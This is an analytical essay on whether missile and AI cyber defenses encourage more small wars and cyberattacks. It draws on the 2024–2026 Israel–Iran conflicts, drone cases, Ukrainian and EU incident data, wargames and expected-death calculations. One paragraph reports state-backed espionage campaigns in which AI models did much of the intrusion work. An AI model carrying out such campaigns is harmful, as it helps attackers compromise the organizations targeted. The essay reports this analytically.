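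That response was much smaller than Israel could have managed, and it is hard to imagine Israel making the same choice if a hundred ballistic missiles had landed on its cities. American pressure also mattered, and the successful defense strengthened that pressure. The defense helped keep Israel from escalating, but it can't have made Israel more cautious about starting the exchange, because Israel had already carried out the Damascus strike that provoked Iran.

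The 99 percent figure for April includes slow drones, which are easier to stop. Fetter and Wright estimate an interception rate of 80 to 85 percent for ballistic missiles in the April and October attacks. In October, Iran fired only ballistic missiles, and dozens got through but killed only one person, a Palestinian in the West Bank. Israel responded on October 26 with its largest attack on Iran until then. American and Israeli officials said it destroyed all of Iran's long-range air defense batteries.

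The difference between the two responses fits the restraint argument, since Israel retaliated more when more missiles landed. It also fits the emboldenment argument, because the United States sent Israel a THAAD battery and about 100 soldiers to operate it before the October strike, so Israel was better protected against an Iranian reply than in April. Iran had also attacked twice by then, which by itself would have pushed Israeli leaders toward a heavier response.

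### June 2025 and the choice to strike first

Israel opened the twelve-day war of June 2025 by attacking Iran's nuclear and missile programs. Bermant thinks Israel's confidence in its missile defense "clearly shaped" this decision, because its leaders believed they could absorb the retaliation with manageable civilian casualties. He offers no record of cabinet discussions, but the inference is reasonable, because a government planning to attack a country that has thousands of missiles must estimate how many will land on its own cities. At least 33 people died in Israel and more than 3,500 were wounded, and the toll would have been far higher without the defenses.

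Bermant gives a second reason in the same passage, that Israel had destroyed much of Iran's Russian-supplied air defense, so Israeli aircraft could operate over Iran at little risk. Hezbollah, which Iran had armed partly to deter an Israeli attack, had also lost most of its leaders in 2024. The day before the war, the International Atomic Energy Agency had found Iran in breach of its nuclear obligations. Any of these could have been the deciding factor.

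Israel has also struck first without missile defenses, bombing an Iraqi reactor in 1981. That raid shows that fear of an enemy getting nuclear weapons can be enough to prompt a strike. But it was a single raid against a state less able to retaliate than Iran, so it doesn't show that Israel would have attacked Iran without missile defenses. The interceptors probably mattered most for the scale of the 2025 campaign, which lasted twelve days and hit targets across Iran.

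### The 2026 war and the supply of interceptors

Before the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Washington sent Patriot and THAAD batteries to the region. On February 9, Bermant warned that American leaders were acting under the illusion that their allies were "missile-proof." A month into the war, Guevara Bader argued more broadly in +972 Magazine's *Iron Dome* collection that missile defenses had radically reduced the cost of going to war, and that a society that doesn't fear war will always live with it.

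In the weeks that followed, this protection ran down quickly. *The War in Iran and Cross-Strait Stability* (Yoder, 2026) cites estimates that the United States and its Gulf allies fired more than 900 Patriot interceptors in the first four days, which is over 150 percent of a year's production.

A limited supply of interceptors matters more in a long war than in a short one. Suppose a state has 800 interceptors, fires two at each missile and stops 90 percent of the missiles until it runs out of interceptors. If its enemy launches 40 missiles a day, the supply lasts ten days.

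| Length of the war | Missiles fired | Missiles that land |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 200 | 20 |
| 10 days | 400 | 40 |
| 20 days | 800 | 440 |

As long as leaders expect a short war, the shortage should do more to discourage them from continuing or escalating the war than from starting it. A government that expects to win in five days can ignore the shortage when it decides to attack, but not if it is still fighting on the tenth day.

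American decisions in 2026 fit this pattern. CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war* reports that General Randy George, then the Army's chief of staff, had warned that the shortage of missile defenses would last into 2030. The United States attacked Iran despite the warning. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, it bombed Iran for about two weeks while Iranian missiles and drones hit American bases in four Arab countries. A ballistic missile got through and killed three American soldiers in Jordan. President Trump said he was considering an attack "bigger than ever before," then shelved the plan after a meeting on July 24.

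According to Ynet's *Trump holds off major Iran escalation after Pentagon warns of interceptor shortage* (2026), the supply of interceptors was central to the discussions about escalation. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had advised that large-scale combat was feasible but could dangerously reduce the number of interceptors left in the Middle East. This is unusually direct evidence that a defense can affect decisions about using force. If leaders hold back because they are running out of interceptors, having enough must previously have made them more willing to keep fighting.

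Besides the shortage, Trump's advisers worried about a wider regional war, relations with the Gulf states, the world economy, and energy and refugee crises, and few if any of them favored the larger attack. Eran Ortal, a retired Israeli general interviewed in *The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause* (Crissy, 2026), cautioned that outsiders can't know whether the shortage was decisive. He thinks a severe shortage doesn't necessarily stop a war.

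Israel had the same problem. Azulay (2026), in *IDF warns depleted stockpiles are undermining readiness for next Iran war*, reports that the Israeli military complained in July that its munitions and interceptors were depleted after about 1,000 days of fighting. The military was then in a dispute with the Treasury over money, so it had a reason to stress the danger.

A shortage of interceptors can also create a motive for attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Israel may suffer from same missile shortage as US*, former Israeli navy commander Eliezer Marom says the shortage gives Iran leverage and that Iran is using the delay to advance its nuclear and missile programs. He fears that Israel may have to strike alone. A state with few interceptors has a strong reason to destroy the enemy's launchers in the first hours of a war, before they use up its supply. Shortages might therefore lead to fewer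 wars, but with heavier attacks at the start.

### What interceptors didn't protect

Iran responded to the 2026 attack partly with weapons that the defenses could stop and partly by blocking the Strait of Hormuz, which the defenses couldn't reopen. The blockade caused a global fuel crisis. Iran also fired on Gulf states that hosted American forces, and by May 10 the United Arab Emirates alone had intercepted 551 ballistic missiles and more than 2,200 drones. The governments that started the war were better protected from its effects than many of the people it harmed.

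The war eventually hurt American leaders through fuel prices and elections. Most Americans opposed it, and in November 2026 the Republican Party lost control of Congress, a defeat that observers widely attributed in part to the war and its economic effects. Interceptors didn't remove this political risk, which Fearon thought made leaders cautious about losing wars. The defeat may restrain future presidents more than any shortage of missiles, but it came too late to affect the decision to attack.

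The war also drew defenses away from other places. Gulf News' *Renewed Iran war raises US missile supply concerns* describes a debate over whether the United States could still fight a wider war. Yoder concludes that the war made the most serious case, a Chinese attack on Taiwan, no more likely and perhaps less likely. He argues that American weakness reassures China that it can wait, while a rapid American buildup might persuade it to attack before its chances got worse. He also notes that American interceptors reportedly stopped more than 99 percent of their targets, which should make China doubt that it could disable American bases with a surprise strike. His argument depends on the United States replacing the missiles it used. It also does not rule out smaller pressure on Taiwan, such as harassment by ships and aircraft, which needs no surprise strike.

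The war was still unsettled in early December 2026, when CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported that Trump said new Israeli strikes would "make sense." The July decision may have postponed the larger attack without ending the danger of one.

### Why Israel's record can't settle the question

No country faced the same enemies as Israel without interceptors, so the closest comparison is Israel before 2011. But its enemies were weaker then. Hamas's first rockets flew only a few kilometers, but by 2012 its rockets could reach Tel Aviv. Israel bought better defenses because the rockets and missiles were improving, so a rise in fighting after 2011 could be due to either the stronger threats or the better defenses.

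Missile defenses alone also can't explain why Israel did not invade Gaza in 2012 but attacked Iran in 2025. Iron Dome was already working in 2012, and Israel had stronger defenses by 2025. The most obvious other cause is the October 7 attack, after which Israeli leaders became much less willing to leave a dangerous enemy alone. In both cases, the defenses may have made it easier for the government to do what it already preferred, which was to avoid a ground war in 2012 and to attack in 2025.

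This reading fits the earlier distinction between satisfied states and states that want to change something. It also makes the hypothesis harder to test, because researchers would need to know what a government wanted to predict a shield's effect. Israel's experience doesn't test Powell's prediction that a protected state will press harder in a nuclear crisis, since no opponent of Israel could threaten it with nuclear weapons.

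### Drones and the attacker's own losses

Missile defenses reduce the damage an attacker suffers from retaliation, while drones reduce its losses in the attack itself. Drones don't reduce the attacker's risk of catastrophe unless losing a drone is also less likely to start a larger war than losing people.

American experience suggests that drones make it easier to start using force. The United States carried out about 400 drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2018 without being at war with it, and it would probably have sent pilots or soldiers on far fewer of those missions. In 2011, the Obama administration told Congress that its operations in Libya, which included armed drones, didn't need congressional approval under the War Powers Resolution, which limits how long a president can fight without it. The administration argued partly that American troops weren't exposed to sustained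 fighting. The low risk to American forces thus weakened a legal restraint on using force as well as a political one.

Surveys also suggest that drones increase public support for attacks. James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke (2015), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, ran experiments in which Americans read about proposed attacks and found more support for using drones than for using ground troops. But a government that wants to avoid casualties can usually send piloted aircraft against a weak opponent at little risk, so the comparison with ground troops probably overstates how much drones increase support.

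Drones did not prevent heavy losses in larger wars. Azerbaijan used them effectively against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020 and still lost about 2,900 soldiers in 44 days.

Whether countries escalate after a loss is a separate question, which Erik Lin-Greenberg tested in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). National security professionals played through the same crisis, except that the opponent shot down a drone in some games and a crewed aircraft in others. Players who lost the drone escalated less. Lin-Greenberg calls this "remote-controlled restraint" and checked it with a survey experiment and historical cases. The players weren't risking real lives or elections, but because only the aircraft changed between games, the comparison isolates the effect of having a crew on board better than anything in Israel's record.

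A real crisis in June 2019 went much the same way. Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. Trump approved strikes on Iran and then called them off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Six months later, a rocket attack in Iraq killed one American contractor. The United States bombed the militia it blamed, and within a week of the contractor's death it killed Qasem Soleimani, Iran's most powerful general. This response was much stronger than the response to the loss of the drone, though other events in between had also raised tension, including an assault on the American embassy in Baghdad.

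If drones make incidents more frequent but each one less dangerous, they could either raise or lower the overall risk of escalation. Eight incidents that each have a 1 in 200 chance of leading to a major war carry about the same total risk as four that each have a 1 in 100 chance. Wargames can help estimate how likely an incident is to escalate, but they are little help in estimating how often incidents happen, because the organizers decide that a crisis has begun.

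Countries are also less restrained when a drone kills someone than when they lose a drone. From October 2023, militias backed by Iran attacked American bases in Iraq and Syria more than 150 times, mostly with drones and rockets. Defenses stopped many of the attacks, and no American soldier died in one for three months. The United States responded with occasional limited strikes. On January 28, 2024, one drone got through to a base in Jordan and killed three soldiers. Five days later, American aircraft hit more than 85 targets.

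## Would stronger cyber defenses produce more small cyberattacks?

If stronger cyber defenses reached everyone, they would probably reduce small attacks as well as large ones, because a software patch that keeps intruders out of a power company can also keep them out of a dentist's office. If they protected only the most important systems, some attackers would probably turn to towns, hospitals and small firms. This shift is the more likely outcome for now, because small organizations often install patches late or not at all.

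### Constant intrusion and little damage

Nuclear rivals can go years without fighting, but states break into one another's computers all the time. Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* describes a dataset of 433 cyber incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2020. Of these, 61 percent were espionage, 28 percent were simple disruption, and under 11 percent were more serious attacks that degraded the target's systems. On a severity scale from 1 to 10, where 10 means mass death, no incident scored above 6. Only 2.8 percent, or about a dozen, won a concession from the target.

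The dataset includes only incidents that became public, so it misses any spying that nobody noticed. But a cyberattack that killed thousands of people would very likely have been reported.

Cyberattacks are also harder to trace than missiles. A government can usually tell where a missile came from within minutes, but it may need months to identify an intruder, who may be working for someone else. Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp (2026) report in *2025 Cyber Activity Balance* that a Russian group that presented itself as independent activists had ties to Russian military intelligence. They found no case in 2025 in which several countries jointly named the culprit in a specific attack on a European Union member. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) warn that AI could make confident attribution impossible, which would further weaken deterrence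 by punishment.

A cyber weapon usually depends on a weakness that the target doesn't know about. A government can parade a missile without making it less useful, but proving that it can shut down a rival's power grid shows the rival what to repair. According to an article in War on the Rocks, this makes secret and costly cyber capabilities poor tools for coercion.

### Why has it stayed small?

One explanation for why governments don't do more damage with cyberattacks is that they fear retaliation, which might include bombs. Lindsay and Gartzke's *Coercion through Cyberspace* applies the stability–instability paradox to cyberspace. If fear of retaliation does explain the restraint, a state whose grid, banks and military command systems have good AI defenses should intrude more often and do more damage, because it has less to fear from cyber retaliation. Its unprotected rival should become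 more careful. But cyber defenses can't stop an air strike, so the effect would be small if governments fear bombs most.

The second explanation is that large cyberattacks are difficult to carry out. Schneider (2026) reviews several versions of this argument in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan think cyber operations are cumbersome because attackers must work to gain and keep access to their targets. Jon Lindsay points out that even Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, had only temporary physical effects. On this view, AI defenses would not embolden anyone. They would make attacks even harder, so protected systems would suffer fewer attacks of every size. The danger would come from AI that helps attackers, since it might remove the difficulty that has kept the damage low.

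Governments may also use cyberattacks as a substitute for force. In June 2019, when President Trump called off air strikes on Iran over a lost drone, American officials told reporters that the United States had launched a cyberattack on Iranian computer systems instead. Schneider and Sarah Kreps think that cyberattacks may stir less emotion than more visible uses of power, which would make them a safer way to respond. If AI defenses blocked this option, there would be fewer cyberattacks but possibly more air strikes and sabotage.

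Contrary to the substitution argument, Gartzke expects in *The Myth of Cyberwar* that cyberattacks will accompany force much more often than they replace it. Two recent operations fit his view. According to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the United States has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its June 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear sites and its January 2026 operation against Venezuela. If Gartzke is right, better defenses would make such raids riskier for the attacker, and perhaps a little rarer.

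The war in Ukraine is the most informative case because Russia has bombed Ukrainian power stations for years and so has little reason not to hack them. Yet it has done far less damage by hacking than with missiles. This leaves technical difficulty and good Ukrainian defenses as the explanations, since neither fear of retaliation nor a preference for milder methods can explain the difference.

### Repairs stop small attacks too

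Software repairs can block small attacks as well as large ones, unlike ballistic missile interceptors, which don't stop border raids. A bank and a village school may run the same product, so one repair can protect both. It also protects users in rival countries, so this part of cyber defense is rarely one-sided. Systems that monitor a network for intruders, however, protect only the organizations that buy and run them.

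How many attacks succeed depends heavily on which targets have AI defenses, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts a year, 20 against critical systems such as grids and banks and 80 against other targets. Without AI defenses, 10 percent of the attempts on critical systems succeed, and 25 percent of the others. AI defenses cut these rates to 1 and 5 percent wherever they are installed.

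| Who has AI defenses | Successful attacks on critical systems | Successful attacks elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| Everyone | 0.2 | 4 | 4.2 |
| Critical systems only, and attackers keep their targets | 0.2 | 20 | 20.2 |
| Critical systems only, and 15 of the 20 attempts move elsewhere | 0.05 | 23.75 | 23.8 |

When everyone has the defenses, the attacker would need more than five times as many attempts to do as well as before. When only critical systems have them, the number of successful attacks rises if at least 8 of the 20 attempts move to weaker targets. These extra attacks happen because the attacker switches to targets it can get into, even though it feels no safer than before.

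Faster repairs could also cause a temporary burst of attacks. Suppose a government has found a hidden weakness in a rival's network and wants to save it for a crisis three years from now. If the weakness has a 90 percent chance of surviving each year, it has a 73 percent chance of lasting until then. If AI repairs reduce the yearly chance to 50 percent, the three-year chance falls to about 13 percent, and the government has a good reason to use the weakness now, at least for spying. American officials believe that a Chinese group they call Volt Typhoon has hidden in American infrastructure for years to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. Better defenses would make such long waits less worthwhile.

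### Are attackers moving to weaker targets?

In late July 2026, the pump at the water treatment plant in Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, stopped. Workers restored the flow within a couple of hours by running the pump manually. McLaughlin (2026) reports in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* that intruders had hit more than 30 water systems in Minnesota and that the FBI confirmed similar attacks in at least seven states. The federal cybersecurity agency later counted more than 100 exposed water systems that attackers had targeted that month, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). A former FBI official told PBS News, in *What we know about the cyberattacks on water systems in 7 states*, that very few of the intrusions disrupted anything.

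Several experts blamed Iran, which was at war with the United States, though two weeks later Washington had not formally accused anyone. Joe Slowik, who tracks foreign hackers, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Iran wanted to show "we can hit you too," even if it couldn't reach New York or Los Angeles. If he is right, this is displacement, because a state that couldn't reach the big cities attacked small towns instead.

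But the intruders may never have tried New York. They seem to have gone after any equipment its owners had left exposed, and Braham's mayor thought his town was a target only because of its technology. Opportunists and displaced attackers both hit weakly protected targets, so a list of victims isn't enough to distinguish them. Good evidence of displacement would show the same attackers giving up on protected targets and turning to weaker ones.

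Ukraine publishes figures that come closer to this. Its national response team handled 5,927 incidents in 2025, 37 percent more than in 2024, according to dev.ua's *In 2025, the number of hostile cyberattacks increased by 37%*. The share that hit central government organizations fell from 26.3 to 19.7 percent, while the share that hit local authorities rose from 31.8 to 35.7 percent. Because the total grew, the number of incidents at central government organizations stayed about the same, which suggests that attackers did not simply move from central to local targets.

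| Target | Incidents in 2024 (calculated from shares) | Incidents in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central government | About 1,135 | 1,170 | +3% |
| Local authorities | About 1,372 | 2,115 | +54% |

Attackers hit central government about as often as before and directed much of their additional effort at local authorities. One would expect this if attackers had more capacity, perhaps because of AI, and used it where defenses were weaker. Local authorities may also have become better at noticing and reporting attacks, which would produce the same numbers.

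In the European Union, attackers reached more victims by going through suppliers. Rottinger and colleagues counted 179 operations in 2025, down from 211 in 2024, but 388 targets, up from 357. In August 2025, a single breach of a Swedish company that provides data services to local governments affected about 200 municipalities and regions. The share of attacks on critical infrastructure that hit health care fell by about 7 percentage points, while the share that hit digital providers rose by more than 9. This does not look like a shift toward easier victims, because hospitals are usually weaker than technology firms. Suppliers are attractive because breaching one can give attackers access to many weak organizations at once.

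Small utilities will be hard to protect even with good AI. The United States has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems, and many have only one or two operators. A former technology chief for Waco, Texas, told McLaughlin that the small computers that open valves and dose chemicals can't be updated on demand. The manufacturer has to certify each fix, the plant may have to shut down, and sometimes no fix exists. Vanderbilt University and a volunteer program for rural utilities are using Pentagon research money to train AI agents to defend water systems in real time, which might help when a fix is delayed or doesn't exist.

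### More attacks, but not worse ones

AI has clearly reduced the human work that state intrusions require. *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and that relied heavily on Anthropic's own model. A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that this use of AI had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe. AI did much of the routine work, and people stepped in mainly to refine its instructions. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and sees only the misuse of its own models, so its report can't show how common such campaigns are.

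Google and Microsoft describe the same trend. Google's analysts see AI giving attackers with few resources the reach of a state (Townsend 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*). Microsoft warns that AI has cut the time an attack takes from days to minutes (Collins 2026, *UK faces the most state-sponsored cyberattacks in Europe*). All three companies sell AI or security products, but their accounts agree with the Ukrainian figures on volume.

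The severity of cyberattacks on Ukraine has not risen with their number. *War in Ukraine's cyberspace*, from Estonia's cybersecurity authority, RIA, describes 2025 as the first year of the full-scale war without a cyberattack that had a major impact on Ukrainian society. In the second half of that year, Ukraine recorded no critical incidents, and high-level ones fell by 17 percent, according to UNN's *No critical cyber incidents recorded in Ukraine by the end of 2025*. In RIA's *Head of SSSCIP*, the head of Ukraine's cyber defense service said that destructive attacks had not become less common, but defenders were stopping many of them early. He thought Russia was often making up for poor quality with quantity.

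In Ukraine, stronger cyber defenses coincided with more small attacks and milder large ones. Critics of AI defenses predict this pattern because they think a protected state will feel free to attack. That explanation doesn't fit here, because Russia was the attacker and Ukraine's defenses didn't protect Russia.

Severity also declined in the European data. Average intensity fell from 2.8 in 2024 to 2.6 in 2025, and the number of operations in the two highest categories fell from 18 to 11. The worst attempts still aimed at physical damage. In April 2025, a Russian-linked group opened a valve at a Norwegian dam and left it running for hours, and in December attackers tried and failed to disrupt energy sites across Poland. Longer trends are less reliable because the same database widened its criteria in 2023, which accounts for part of the later increase (Bund, Rottinger and Zettl-Schabath,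 2025, *Cyber Conflict Briefing*). Most of the data also end in 2025, when AI-run campaigns were new, so severity could still rise.

### How secure players behaved in a nuclear crisis

Military command systems are the most dangerous target, and no public record shows how leaders behave when a rival breaks into them. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) studied this question with a wargame in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. The 580 players formed 115 teams, and each team played the cabinet of a nuclear state in a dispute with an equally strong rival. In the first crisis, the rival stirred up an uprising in a contested region. In the second, it invaded and considered using nuclear weapons.

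The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. Some teams had an "exploit," a secret way to temporarily stop the rival from launching nuclear weapons. Some learned that the rival could do the same to them.

| Group | Put nuclear forces on alert, first crisis | Used the exploit, first crisis | Used the exploit, second crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
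| Exploit, own systems secure | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit, own systems vulnerable | 38% | About half as many | 92% | 11% |
| No exploit, own systems vulnerable | 28% | – | – | 0% |
| No exploit, own systems secure | 28% | – | – | 0% |

The exploit worked like a temporary missile shield because it kept a rival from launching missiles in retaliation. Every team that used nuclear weapons had an exploit. With fewer than 30 teams in a typical group, 21 percent is only about six teams and 11 percent about three, so the difference between the two groups with exploits could easily be chance. The difference between teams with and without an exploit is much less likely to be chance. If about nine teams used nuclear weapons and the exploit made no difference, the probability that all nine would have had one is less than 1 in 500.

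In the first crisis, secure teams used the exploit about twice as often as vulnerable ones. This is the most direct experimental support for the idea that a state with good defenses would launch more cyberattacks in a limited dispute. In the second crisis, vulnerable teams used it slightly more often, and some said they had to act before their rival did. That fits the argument in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) that cyber operations calm some crises and worsen others, depending on the situation.

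Players also trusted cyberattacks too much. In the second crisis, just over 30 percent of the teams without an exploit planned to use one anyway. Of the 43 teams that planned attacks on the rival's nuclear forces, 39 included the cyberattack, and 19 of those combined it with other operations, such as air strikes.

Among players whose teams had a vulnerability and no exploit, 60 percent in the first crisis and 48 percent in the second reported that the vulnerability led to greater nuclear restraint. But some vulnerable teams gave launch authority to lower commanders or automatic systems so that a cyberattack couldn't stop them from retaliating. One team told its commanders to launch if the rival successfully attacked its command network. Strong AI defenses would remove the reason for such orders, but also a reason for caution.

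The game is limited evidence because the researchers deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one would probably be, no opponent responded to the teams' moves, and only 15 percent of the players identified as cyber experts and 16 percent as nuclear experts. Experienced players may also react less to technology. In CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, a randomized set of crisis games from early 2023, players had at least ten years of national security experience, and the rival's level of AI had no observable effect on their strategy. Those games varied what players knew about the rival's AI, not how safe the players were, so they don't contradict the earlier result.

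How a state builds its defenses could matter as much as how good they are. Schneider argues that attackers are most tempted by networks with a few large hubs, because they can be fairly sure that one successful attack will do lasting damage. An AI system that ran all of a country's nuclear communications from one center might stop nearly every intrusion and still be such a hub. A network with many small nodes and several paths between them leaves the attacker less certain of doing lasting damage, but it costs more and is harder to control. If that network also carries ordinary military traffic, an attack meant for a conventional unit could reach nuclear forces by mistake.

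## When is more low-level conflict an acceptable price, and how can it be lowered?

A defense that leads to more small wars can still save lives on average if the catastrophe it makes less deadly was likely enough to begin with. How many extra wars would cancel the gain depends mostly on the chance that a small conflict ends in strategic attack, which nobody knows. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, small conflicts could almost double before a half-effective defense stopped saving lives. If it is 1 in a million, an increase of about 2 percent would cancel the gain.

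### The break-even point

The calculation adds the effectiveness of the defense to the earlier formula for expected harm:

expected deaths = *r* × (*L* + ε(1 − *e*)*D*)

Here *r* is the number of small conflicts in some period and *L* is the number of deaths in each. The chance that a small conflict escalates to a catastrophe is ε, a catastrophe would kill *D* people without the defense, and the defense prevents a share *e* of those deaths.

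Suppose each small conflict kills 1,000 people, a catastrophe would kill 50 million, and the defense prevents half of those 50 million deaths. If 1 conflict in 1,000 escalates, the average death toll per conflict is 51,000 without the defense and 26,000 with it, so the number of conflicts could rise by 96 percent before total deaths returned to their original level. If 1 in a million escalates, the averages are 1,050 and 1,025, and a rise of only 2.4 percent would return deaths to that level.

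| Chance that a small conflict escalates | Expected deaths per conflict without a defense | Rise in conflicts that cancels a 50% effective defense | Rise that cancels a 90% effective defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 51,000 | 96% | 750% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,000 | 71% | 300% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,500 | 20% | 43% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,050 | 2.4% | 4.5% |

These figures are illustrative and assume that the shield does not change ε. If a half-effective shield doubled ε from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, the average would return to 51,000 deaths per conflict, and the shield would save no lives even if the number of conflicts stayed the same.

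There have been too few disputes between nuclear states to show which row applies. Kroenig and Trager counted 46 from 1950 to 1992, and none ended in a nuclear attack. We would expect that result whether the chance of a dispute ending in one were 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. By the usual 95 percent standard, the record doesn't rule out a chance of 6 percent. Showing that the chance is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 disputes without a catastrophe.

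The size of the catastrophe matters as much as its probability. If smoke from burning cities ruined harvests worldwide and five billion people died, a 1 in a million chance of that would weigh as much as a 1 in 10,000 chance of the catastrophe assumed in the table.

### Who bears the extra conflicts

The formula adds up everyone's deaths, but governments mostly count the deaths of their own citizens. Suppose two rivals back opposing sides in small conflicts in a third country. Each conflict kills 1,000 people there, and 1 in 10,000 leads to a catastrophe that would kill 25 million people in each rival country. One rival then gets a shield that would prevent half of its own deaths in a catastrophe. If the shield leads to 15 conflicts instead of 10, expected deaths change as follows.

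| | No shield, 10 conflicts | Shield, 15 conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Protected state | 25,000 | 18,750 |
| Its rival | 25,000 | 37,500 |
| Third country | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Total | 60,000 | 71,250 |

Expected deaths fall by a quarter in the protected state, so its government would have good reason to call the shield a success, but total expected deaths rise by 19 percent.

Third countries have often suffered in conflicts between rival powers. The Korean War killed more than two million people, most of them Korean, while the American and Soviet homelands went untouched. In 2026 Iran responded to an American and Israeli attack partly by firing on Gulf states that hosted American forces. People in these places have no vote on whether a great power builds defenses against catastrophic attack.

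### Small wars that draw in great powers

The analysis so far treats *r* and ε as independent, but more small wars may also make each crisis more dangerous. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes two ways this could happen. In the direct one, a small war breaks out, great powers join on opposing sides, their involvement creates pressure to escalate, and attempts to calm the crisis fail.

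If a great-power war would itself be a catastrophe, multiplying the chances of the last three steps gives a number close to ε. Suppose each chance is 1 in 10, so that 1 small war in 1,000 becomes a great-power war. If AI raised each chance by half, to 15 percent, about 1 in 300 would. A shield would then have to prevent 70 percent of the damage just to offset the increase.

Several current disputes already involve outside powers in ways that could widen the conflict. A clash between Chinese and Philippine ships near Second Thomas Shoal, a disputed reef, could bring in the United States through its defense treaty with the Philippines. At least six outside states support a side in Sudan's civil war, and a planned Russian naval base there would bring Russian and American ships close together in the Red Sea.

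None of the Cold War's dozens of proxy wars became a war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues argue that leaders were nonetheless managing a high risk, sometimes barely. American warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. But proxy wars didn't cause those alarms, and operators resolved them all, so the alarms are also evidence that the safeguards worked. Proxies can even keep great powers apart. Russia fought through proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014 to 2022, and its confrontation with NATO became much more dangerous only after it sent in its own army.

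Kempkey and colleagues think AI may weaken the things that contained past crises. Leaders had hours to decide, they could talk to each other, and they could usually blame a local ally's attack on the ally rather than on the great power backing it. Autonomous weapons might hit a great power's forces by mistake, and faked videos might make a genuine reassurance harder to believe. AI could also improve early warning and communication. Kempkey and colleagues are more confident that small wars raise the risk than that the increase is large.

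The indirect way is a general worsening of relations, as small wars shift alliances, break down norms and give great powers a place to test new weapons. Researchers recorded 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since their data began in 1946. If this effect is real, expected deaths grow faster than the number of conflicts. With the 1 in 1,000 figures, a half-effective shield that led to 50 percent more conflicts would still reduce expected deaths by 24 percent, but by only 5 percent if the extra conflicts also raised ε by a quarter.

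The 2026 Iran war is a test of the indirect mechanism. It used up many American munitions, which might have tempted China to move against Taiwan. Swaine (2026), in *Will China and the United States Pursue Strategic Stability?*, thinks the war almost certainly didn't change the course of that dispute, because long-term political trends drive it. One war that didn't spread is weak evidence about future wars, but it suggests that the multiplier is sometimes close to 1.

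### Warheads built in response to interceptors

A rival that fears for its ability to retaliate can add warheads, which raises *D* again. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, argue that this will happen even if the American shield doesn't work, because military planners prepare for what a defense might become. Suppose a rival has 200 warheads and the shield could stop only 20. If the rival's planners feared that the shield would eventually stop 150, they might build 150 more. In a war, 330 warheads would then arrive, compared with 200 if there had been no shield and no buildup. Deaths would rise by a smaller proportion than warheads, since the first warheads would already have destroyed the largest cities.

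New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, so the law no longer prevents either country from deploying more. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the treaty had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. Lamb and Grego expect that Russia could quickly put more warheads on its existing missiles.

In 2018 Russian President Vladimir Putin announced new delivery systems and presented them as a response to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had restricted missile defenses. A Harvard professor who has met Russian and Chinese nuclear experts for decades writes in Naked Capitalism's *Golden Dome Dangers* (2025) that fear of American missile defense has been a constant theme of those meetings.

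It is much less clear how many of these weapons Russia and China would have built anyway. CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity* notes that both were expanding their missile forces for years before Golden Dome, and CSIS's *Three Truths About the End of New START* rejects the idea that the treaty's end starts an arms race. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, quoted by NIPP (2026), argued that Russia had already stopped implementing the treaty in 2023, but at a hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), a senator cited reports that Moscow was still keeping to the main limits. After the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty, it and Russia agreed to large cuts in 2002 and 2010. The withdrawal led to new kinds of Russian weapons, but not to more deployed warheads.

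A rival's response can also raise ε. The rival might plan to launch its missiles on the first warning of an attack, or let local commanders fire without orders, so that a disarming strike couldn't prevent retaliation. Either change makes an accidental war more likely. A shield that attacks missiles in their first minutes of flight would add to the danger, because its owner would have to automate the decision to fire.

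### When leaders trust a shield too much

A government's belief in its own shield affects how many conflicts it enters, its rival's belief in the shield affects how many warheads the rival builds, and the shield's actual effectiveness determines how many people die. The worst case is a shield that both governments believe in but that fails.

Suppose the owner believes its shield is 90 percent effective and that 1 in 1,000 small conflicts escalates. The owner then expects 6,000 deaths per conflict instead of 51,000, so it might tolerate three times as many conflicts and still expect to save lives. But if the shield is only 30 percent effective, tripling the number of conflicts more than doubles expected deaths compared with having no shield and no extra conflicts.

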